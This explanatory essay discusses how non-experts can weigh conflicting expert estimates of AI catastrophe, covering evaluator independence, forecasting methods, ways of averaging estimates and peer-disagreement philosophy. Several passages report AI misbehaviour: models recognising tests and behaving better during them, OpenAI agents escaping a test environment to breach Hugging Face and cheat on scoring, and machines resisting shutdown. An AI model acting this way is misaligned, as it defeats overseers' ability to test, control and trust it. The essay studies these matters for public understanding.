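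Silence can even be a warning, depending on what the company normally publishes. If the company in the earlier test for H always hides an alarming result and always publishes a reassuring one, an outsider who knows this policy can infer from silence that the result was alarming, and she should raise her probability for H from 10% to 33%. If the company also hides half of its reassuring results, silence has a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false, so she should raise her probability only to 15%. If the company never publishes results, she learns nothing from its silence.

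However, we do not need secret evidence to explain Coxon's warning. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. His argument was about competition. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (reported in Mills 2026, *Scoop*). An outsider can assess that claim from what she knows about other industries.

### Making private evidence checkable

The simplest remedy is to publish the evidence. In late November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The papers included a new theoretical attack, and some people feared that it had broken the new post-quantum encryption standards. Outside cryptographers read the papers and concluded that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, as Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM explains in ITPro's *Anthropic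 research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. IBM developed the algorithms behind those standards, so he had a reason to defend them. But his interest is much less worrying because any other cryptographer could check his claim against the same papers and point out a mistake.

Companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and the results. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests once the company releases the model, but they have to trust the company's account of tests on models it doesn't release. The company also decides which tests to include.

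Even the people who run a test may misjudge a model. Coxon says that models now detect when they are being tested and take this into account in their answers. Suppose this sometimes leads a model that could escape control to behave well during the test, so that the chance of an alarming result if H is true falls from 90% to 40%. A reassuring result would then lower the probability of H from 10% to only 7.7%, instead of to 1.4%. An insider who trusts the test as much as before will be too confident that the model is safe.

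Independent evaluators can examine evidence that a company would not make public. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Before this investigation, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account. Now sceptics and worriers can discuss the same facts, although they still draw different conclusions.

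Evaluators invited by a company may hesitate to offend it and may not know what it hasn't shown them. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies. Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a date for outside evaluators to start. Outsiders can trust an evaluator more if the evaluator chooses what to examine, publishes without the company's approval and does not depend on the company for future work.

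### A discovery that a government could confirm

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but withheld their methods. Outsiders could not check the mathematics and might reasonably have suspected the companies of exaggerating what their models could do.

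But she could also rely on statements from two government agencies. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse did not name the companies, but two days later they wrote that the American announcement referred to their findings.

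The British agency gains nothing if investors think more highly of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it employs people who can judge such a discovery. Checking a weakness is much easier than finding one. The agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its confirmation adds more if its own cryptographers then checked the mathematics, because they could have caught a mistake. If the agency, like Goldman's disciples, only repeated what the Americans had told it, an outsider has little more than the US government's word.

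Others acted as if the discovery was real. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the replacement of their encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". Two governments also agreed, which Cloudflare's interest in selling security would not explain.

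Officials confirmed only that the weaknesses exist. Whitehouse also said he did not expect criminals to exploit them, but that is a prediction about what people will do, and it could be wrong even if his agency's mathematics is correct.

Predictions of catastrophe are much harder for an inspector to confirm. But if Anthropic opened all its files to the British agency, officials could check how much of its research AI does, how its models behave in tests and whether Hubinger is right that the company has no plan for making superintelligence safe. They could also check whether AI can make itself more intelligent without human help, which is the sign Coxon told the public to watch for. An outsider who trusted the agency could then revise her opinion on each of these points without seeing the files.

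The officials could not confirm in the same way that the chance of extinction is above 10%. That chance depends on models nobody has built, safety methods nobody has invented, and how companies and governments respond in the meantime. Big Technology therefore calls such percentages guesswork, but evidence could still make one estimate more reasonable than another. Proof that AI was improving itself without human help, for example, would be a good reason to raise most of them. The officials would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe was once AI was doing this, and Irving and Nanda, who have both worked inside these companies, give very different answers.

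## AI safety experts who use different methods

Experts who have seen the same tests can still disagree if they have different ideas about what counts as evidence. Some AI safety researchers reason from general principles about what very capable machines would do. Others run experiments on current models, extrapolate from past events and trends, or study how quickly people and organisations take up new technology. An outsider deciding whose estimate to believe therefore also has to ask which method suits the question.

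### Arguments about advanced agents

Researchers can't experiment on a machine far more capable than people until someone builds one, so they have to reason in advance about what it would do. The first step, as Alexander summarizes it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will be more intelligent than people.

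The next step is usually instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals seek similar means. A machine trying to cure cancer and one trying to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. If engineers cannot reliably control a machine's goals, a very capable one might resist being switched off even though nobody intended it to.

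The best reason to take such arguments seriously is that people can learn of a danger from them before anything has gone wrong. Direct evidence that AI can kill everyone would come too late to be useful.

Arguments about AI can go wrong when they use vague words. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the ordinary sense in which one model is more intelligent than another. This answers the objection to the word, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters later in the argument, because a machine that has to wait for results may gain power more slowly.

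Long arguments also magnify small disagreements. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each of which has some probability given the ones before it. Someone who gives every step 72.5% arrives at a 20% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives every step 26% arrives at 0.12%. Neither probability is absurd for any single step. The calculation assumes only one route to catastrophe. With ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

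### Experiments on current models

An experimenter can put a model in a situation where it could cheat, copy itself or avoid being shut down, and record how often it does. Other researchers can repeat the test, and people who distrust long chains of reasoning can look at the result.

Experiments can also correct impressions that people get from easier tests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distinguish open-ended tasks from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI systems have improved very fast. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Someone who had seen only AI's record on checkable problems, such as mathematical proofs, might have expected a better result.

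But an experiment is direct evidence only about the models and situations it covers. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a researcher can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 0.3% of such cases, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks. The figure does not apply if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, and it may not apply to next year's model. The rejected papers show only what agents did with the tools they had in 2026, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

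### Base rates and trends

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for whatever is special about the case. Superforecasters have done well this way on ordinary political and economic questions. Starting from a base rate also protects forecasters from being persuaded by vivid stories, since added details can make a story more convincing while making it less likely.

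The difficulty is deciding which past events are similar. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* cases. If advanced AI is like 100 earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, the rule gives a risk of 1/102, or about 1%. If it is more like the arrival of a cleverer species, the obvious case is the spread of humans, after which many large mammals died out. One case with one bad outcome gives 2/3. Most of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumptions, because a single case is very little evidence, but 1% depends just as much on the decision to treat AI as one more technology.

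Trends can mislead too, as when superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. One remedy is to forecast smaller disasters that people can observe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI killing anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

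If small AI disasters become common, that will be a reason to expect larger ones. The absence of small disasters is less reassuring if the conceptual argument is right, because a machine that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win would not cause small ones first.

### How institutions adopt technology

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call the technology transformative. But they think it will transform society more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. Medicine is their main example. If a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, an AI system that made discovery instantaneous would still leave an eight-year wait. Saving more time would require changes to how people test and regulate drugs, and Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study how to make them.

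This method's advantage is that it uses evidence about what people actually do with inventions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is more like electricity and the internet than a new species. They describe slow adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous, and a tool for predicting sepsis that failed in hospitals. A researcher who tested models only in a laboratory would miss these obstacles.

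*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of the 2025 essay, argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The successes of AI forecasters that Astral Codex Ten reported are a reason to distrust the essay's claims about the limits of AI, but they don't weaken the evidence that adoption is slow.

A more serious limitation is that AI can affect organisations that have not adopted it. OpenAI's models did not need Hugging Face's approval to break into its systems in July 2026. Slow adoption may delay cures, unemployment and careless use by hospitals or armies, but it offers much less protection against AI that acts without permission. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption for protection and want society to become more resilient. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

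### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed so much about AI risk. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the result.

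The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

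The sceptics first read a series of essays on the dangers of AI. Participants then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
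|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence was partly a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement either. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and its list for the other side largely matched the other side's own.

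Opponents in other fields also rarely convert one another. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might bring the groups closer by 2030. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael gave it 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake hardly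 would. If it did not, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting the two outcomes by their probability gives an expected gap of about 21.5 points, roughly 5% smaller than before.

The 5% measures how much the two groups expected to converge, so it is little guide to how far a surprising result would move them. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later raise her estimate above 1%, because her current estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%. The median sceptic would have made a tenfold increase, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

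The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

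The two groups gave different dates because they used different methods. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

They also disagreed about whom to trust. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group would have been much less worried if they did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates at all. An outsider looking for a judge both sides would accept would therefore need someone other than these researchers.

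### Unfamiliarity or selection

Many AI experts may be unconcerned because they have never studied the arguments. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience from universities, companies and AI safety organisations. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

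Field reported that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results suggest that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% were unfamiliar with it. The least concerned participants knew least about such concepts. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

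Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An outsider can't infer from this how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics considered a 1% risk alarmingly high, so a person could agree with Field's statement and still give a very low estimate.

If researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried. But those who know the arguments could also be more worried because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Suppose 20% of researchers are worried before they read anything, and 60% of them later learn about instrumental convergence, compared with 15% of the others. Half of the researchers who know the term will then be worried, compared with about 11% of those who don't, even though nobody has changed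 their mind. The theist majority among philosophers of religion poses the same problem.

Field's results suggest that unfamiliarity explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squared, this is about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers, or somewhat more if the answers were noisy. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases about AI risk, and their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

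In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics spent much longer learning the arguments, and the median sceptic's forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points. But these sceptics had already heard the case for concern in the tournament and rejected it. Suppose only 30 of 100 forecasters would find the arguments convincing. If those 30 are convinced during the tournament and the organisers choose sceptics from the other 70, the arguments will convince nobody in the follow-up.

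So unfamiliarity does not explain why these sceptics were unconcerned, though it may still explain the views of some engineers who have never encountered the arguments. Selection probably explains part of the pattern in both groups. To separate selection from the effect of learning the arguments, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a long course on AI safety or on another subject, and record their opinions before and after.

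### Which experts to count

In September 2026 the writer Richard Hanania asked what non-experts should do with experts' estimates of AI risk. He thinks people can generally trust a consensus, but he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". He cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it above 25%.

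At least three-quarters of the researchers put the chance at 1% or more, so they largely agreed that the danger was not negligible, but they were divided about whether it was above or below 10%. An outsider may find that experts agree on a rough question but still disagree on a more exact one.

A survey of another group might find a different consensus. AI safety researchers have thought most about the danger, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried. A commenter in *tetlock on low ai xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that selection may also affect generalist forecasters. Those who became worried may have left to work on AI safety, leaving a group that is less worried than forecasters originally were.

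Machine learning researchers know how models work, but the question of human extinction by AI extends well beyond machine learning, just as what killed the dinosaurs is a question that extends beyond palaeontology. Nobody has shown that they are an expert, in Goldman's sense, on the whole question, but people are experts on parts of it. Engineers know what models can do, virologists know how hard it would be to make a pandemic that killed everyone, and economists know how firms adopt new machines.

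An outsider may pick experts who tell her what she expects to hear. She can reduce that risk by choosing each expert for their knowledge of one part of the question, before she looks at their answers. She will still need someone to put the parts together, and that person will have to rely on the kind of conceptual argument that divided the 22 participants.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

An outsider might prefer to combine the two groups' final estimates into one. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. She could instead turn both into odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

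√(0.2/0.8 × 0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 0.0173.

That is a probability of about 1.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of the odds to combine two opponents' forecasts for the near-term questions.

Which rule is better depends on why the groups disagree. If the outsider thinks one group understands the danger and the other does not, but has no idea which, she should take the arithmetic mean, which is 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both groups are making noisy guesses, and that a guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

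The two means also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an event is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. Her geometric mean rises from 1.7% to 8%, whether she combines the estimates before or after she updates them. Her arithmetic mean rises to 36% if she updates the combined figure, but only to 28% if she updates each group's estimate and then averages them with equal weights. But if she assumes that one of the groups is right, the event also makes the concerned group more likely to be right, so she should raise its weight from 50% to 64%. She then gets 36% whether she updates before or after averaging.

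Each rule handles very small estimates poorly. One sceptic began the study at 0.0000001%. The geometric mean of the odds combines that figure with 20% to give about 0.0016%, so one person's extreme confidence can overwhelm everyone else's opinion. The arithmetic mean barely changes whether a sceptic says 0.12% or a millionth of that.

The groups' sizes matter as much as the rule. The study had 11 people on each side because its organisers chose them that way, so an even split says nothing about how experts in general divide. If every concerned expert says 20% and every sceptic 0.12%, the combined estimate depends on the mixture as follows:

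| Share of concerned experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | anything from 0.12% to 20% |
| 75% | 15% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 13% | 20% |

Each person's estimate stays the same throughout this table, yet the two means range from 0.2% to 18%. An organisation that wanted a high or low figure could get one by choosing whom to ask and how to average their answers.

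### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not use estimates of the probability of extinction from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), they argue that people trust probabilities because most that they encounter come from a tested method, which these estimates lack. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on the number without asking for their evidence.

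Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister cannot provide that explanation by citing a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey.

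They are right that the numbers alone deserve little trust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Harford quotes, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A policy justified at 10% but not at 2% would depend on a distinction that experts cannot reliably make.

Some policies don't require a precise estimate of the risk. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Someone who reasons this way only needs to know whether the risk is clearly above some low threshold, and the experts disagree less about that.

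A government also cannot avoid relying on controversial beliefs by ignoring the estimates. If it lets companies build ever more capable AI without restriction, it imposes whatever risk there is on everyone, and it can justify that only by assuming the risk is small or the benefits outweigh it. Reasonable people reject these assumptions too, and no tested method supports them.

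## Believing and acting without choosing a side

A person who can't tell which experts are right may still have to make a decision that depends on the answer. Michael Huemer argues that when experts are widely divided, ordinary people should suspend judgement. As Worsnip explains the argument, the experts' failure to agree suggests that the truth is very hard to find with the evidence available, so someone who knows less would be arrogant to think she could find it herself.

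This is a good reason not to settle the question alone, but it does not help her decide how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who disagree about an action still have to choose what to do, unlike people who disagree only about what is true.

### When a decision cannot wait

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two doctors who examine the same dangerously ill patient and read the same research. Only two theories could explain his symptoms, and each calls for a different treatment. One doctor is 65% confident in theory A because it is simpler, and the other is 65% confident in theory B because it fits the data better.

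Suppose the patient's daughter has to decide. Each treatment has an 80% chance of saving him if its theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Without treatment, his chance is 10%. If she gives each theory a credence of 0.5, she should expect either treatment to save him with a probability of

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

She can suspend judgement about the theories for as long as she likes, but if she also puts off treatment, she lowers his chance of survival by 40 percentage points. Brennan's agnostic had nothing to decide, so suspending judgement did no harm.

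Suppose there is a third treatment that has a 55% chance of saving him whichever theory is true. Each doctor expects the treatment for the theory they favour to work 59% of the time, so neither would choose the third. But the daughter should choose it, because she gives each of the other two only a 50% chance. Someone who does not take a side can have good reason to choose an option that no expert recommends.

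The daughter could compare the treatments only because she had a credence in each theory. Suspending judgement alone would have been too crude. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two theists and an atheist who are equally good judges. If all three suspended judgement, the atheist's opinion would count for as much as the two theists' opinions combined. Credences allow finer compromises. An atheist who gives God's existence a credence of 0.1 and an agnostic who gives it 0.5 can both move to 0.3.

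### Giving both sides equal weight

Christensen and the philosopher Adam Elga think that people who disagree with an epistemic peer should generally move their credences towards the peer's. Elga calls his version the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). Suppose that before a person thinks a question through, she believes she would have a 50% chance of being right if she and her adviser disagreed. On this view, she should still think this after they disagree, unless she has learned something relevant about the circumstances, such as that her adviser was drunk.

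Elga supports this with the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and consider each other equally good at it. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude, without learning the result of any race, that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge, which Elga thinks is absurd.

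Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records who work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. He thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. But if the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably dismiss it, because comparing an answer with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Her reason to suspect her friend's method would not depend on her own calculation being correct.

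Elga argues that the equal weight view does not require people to give up most of their political and philosophical convictions, although it seems to. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also argued about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these issues. Ann therefore never considered Beth equally likely to be right about abortion, so she does not have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

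An outsider can't use this defence, because she has no opinions about souls or rights that would give her a reason to trust Beth less than Ann. If both women seem equally careful and well informed, she has to treat them alike.

### Kelly's objection

Kelly thinks the equal weight view neglects how well each person has reasoned. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One gives the claim 0.2 and the other 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, as if the evidence no longer mattered once they had formed opinions about it. Two peers could also misread evidence that supports 0.3, arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, and settle on 0.8. Kelly doubts that two people can make an unreasonable belief reasonable just by comparing their opinions.

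He proposes that people should take account of both the original evidence and their peers' opinions of it. For example, if a mathematician has found a valid proof and a colleague rejects it, she should become a little less confident, because she might have made a mistake. But she need not move halfway to the colleague's view, since a valid proof is extremely strong evidence. If all her colleagues independently rejected it, she could no longer reasonably be almost certain, even though she was right. *More hope for conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence of one's own fallibility should change one's beliefs about the original question, but argues that if it should, some compromise with peers probably follows.

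An outsider does not need to settle this dispute. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally well-informed people assign a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 may reasonably assign it 0.5. An outsider could give more weight to the better reasoning only if she could recognise it, and she has trouble doing that. Still, if Kelly is right, an expert who refuses to compromise may be responding correctly to the evidence, so the outsider should not take his refusal as a sign of bias.

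### Averaging the experts

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) extends equal weight into a general policy for forming beliefs. Lewis thinks people should give their own impression of a question no more weight than that of any other equally capable person, and almost no weight compared with the judgement of experts. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock.

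In one of Lewis's examples, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. Adam gives the claim that a certain tree is an oak a credence of 0.8, and Beatrice gives it 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should give it 0.6. Their Brier penalties show what he gains:

| | Penalty if it is an oak | Penalty if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Beatrice (0.4) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
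| Average of their penalties | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Oliver (0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Whatever the tree is, Oliver's penalty is 0.04 lower than he could expect from copying Adam or Beatrice at random. If their credences are *a* and *b*, the reduction is ((*a* − *b*)/2)², which grows as they disagree more. He doesn't need to know which of them is the better judge to get this benefit. But on any tree, one of them does better than he does, and if both are badly wrong, he will be too.

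When experts are divided, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer, even if one argument seems decisive. For instance, a student might learn that a minimum wage makes employers dismiss workers whose labour is worth less than the minimum, and conclude that it must be a bad policy. But economists know this argument too, and Lewis cites a poll in which 38 economists were fairly evenly divided over whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. The student has probably missed something that the economists know.

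Lewis would give more weight to people who are better informed or less biased, but choosing the weights brings back the problem of identifying experts. If one expert gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and another 0.8, an outsider who puts 90% of the weight on the first arrives at 0.26, and one who puts 90% on the second arrives at 0.74. Elga distinguishes the question of how good an adviser is from how to use the adviser's opinion once we know this, and says he has no substantive answer to the first question.

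An outsider who gives the experts equal weight doesn't have to rank them, but the average still depends on whom she includes, as it did with the estimates of AI risk. She has to keep out charlatans, but they are usually easier to recognise than the better of two real experts, so averaging is easier for her than picking a winner.

A plain average can also lose information when experts have seen different evidence. Suppose two doctors each start at even odds, see the results of separate, independent tests, and become 80% confident in the same diagnosis. Their average is 80%, but each result favours the diagnosis by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, which makes it 94% probable.

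### Asking for advice instead of a verdict

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey distinguishes two ways of relying on an expert. An outsider can treat the expert as an authority, whose word replaces her own reasons, or as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else she knows. Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers. If an outsider treats two experts as authorities and they contradict each other, she can't compare their claims, because she has put aside the reasons she would need to do so.

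Linda Zagzebski defends deferring to authority by citing experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green only 75% of the time, so they are right 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. Similarly, a layperson who sometimes overrules a more reliable expert will tend to make more mistakes than one who always defers. Lackey replies that the layperson would do even better by following the expert except when she knew he was wrong, which she could know only by using her own background knowledge.

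Jurors already treat experts as advisers when they hear witnesses for both sides. Hospital ethics consultants likewise explain the options, listen to a family's concerns and answer questions, but seldom tell the family what to do.

Lackey thinks disagreement between advisers can be useful, because it gives the person they advise more evidence to weigh. The patient's daughter, for example, could learn why one doctor cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. She could also learn from what they agree on. If she began with ten possible explanations of the illness, a random guess would be right 10% of the time. If both doctors correctly ruled out the same eight, a guess between the remaining two would be right 50% of the time. She might then ask what test would distinguish those two, or what each doctor would do if the other were right.

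Lackey says an outsider can at least tell which adviser explains the issues more clearly and listens better. These are good qualities in an adviser but weak evidence about who is right, as Köhler's performance on *Anne Will* showed.

A complete novice may also be unable to weigh advice at all. Lackey considers someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue and cannot evaluate the answer. She replies that this person may still have good evidence that the scientist is reliable, and can therefore give his testimony great weight. This works with one scientist, but if two equally respected scientists disagree about the residue, the evidence of their reliability does not favour either answer.

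### Estimates that recommend the same act

An outsider sometimes does not need to know who is right, because the same act is best on several of the experts' estimates. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for £5 million. It would halve the chance of a flood that would cause £1,000 million of damage. If the chance of a flood is *p*, the barrier prevents an expected loss, in millions, of

*p* × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500*p*.

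This exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1%.

| Estimated chance of a flood | Expected loss prevented (£ million) | Net benefit (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.6 | −4.4 |
| 2% | 10 | 5 |
| 17% | 85 | 80 |

Experts who say 2% and 17% disagree greatly about the danger, but either estimate justifies building the barrier. Only the 0.12% estimate is a reason not to build. Giving equal weight to 0.12% and 2% yields 1.06%, which is barely enough to justify the barrier. The choice of averaging rule can also make no difference to the decision. The two rules for combining AI experts' estimates gave 10% and 1.7%, both above a threshold of 1%.

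The threshold itself depends on other disputed figures. In general, the barrier is worth building when the chance of a flood is greater than

cost / (share of the risk removed × loss).

| Loss (£ million) | Share of the risk removed | Threshold | Estimates that favour building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 2% and 17% |
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% | none |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | all three |

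The town therefore needs to know what engineers think of the barrier as well as what hydrologists think of the river. It also has to decide how bad a flood and any resulting deaths would be, which it cannot do from knowledge of rivers alone. Worsnip makes a similar point about epidemiologists, who know how a virus spreads but have no special expertise in weighing the risk of infection against the harm of isolation.

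Averaging experts' answers to each question separately can lead to a decision that all of them would reject. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier. One expert thinks a flood is 17% likely and that the barrier would remove 2% of the risk. Another thinks a flood is 2% likely and that the barrier would remove 15% of the risk. The expected saving is £3.4 million on the first expert's figures and £3 million on the second's, so neither would build it. But averaging gives a 9.5% chance of a flood and an 8.5% reduction in risk, for an expected saving of about £8.1 million, which would favor building. The town should calculate the expected saving on each expert's figures before averaging.

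Experts may also agree that a measure is worthwhile but disagree about whether it can wait. Suppose that a survey next year has an even chance of showing that there is no danger, and that a tenth of the risk falls before then. Waiting saves the town an expected £2.5 million, because it may not need the barrier. On the 2% estimate, the town gives up £1 million of protection by waiting, so it should wait. On the 17% estimate, it gives up £8.5 million, so it should build now.

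### When the assumed loss is enormous

This kind of calculation can make almost any small probability decisive. If a measure costs 5 and halves the risk, the threshold probability is 10 divided by the loss. For a loss of a billion, that is 1 in 100 million. Someone who wanted the measure could win the argument by describing a worse disaster, without giving any evidence that the disaster was likely. Blaise Pascal's wager has the same difficulty. He argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, but a rival god who punished Pascal's followers could offer an infinite reward too.

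Similarly, a precaution may have its own small chance of causing a disaster. Halving a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion reduces the expected loss by 500. But if the precaution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the same loss, it adds 1,000. The decision then depends on comparing two tiny probabilities, and experts are unlikely to know either of them well.

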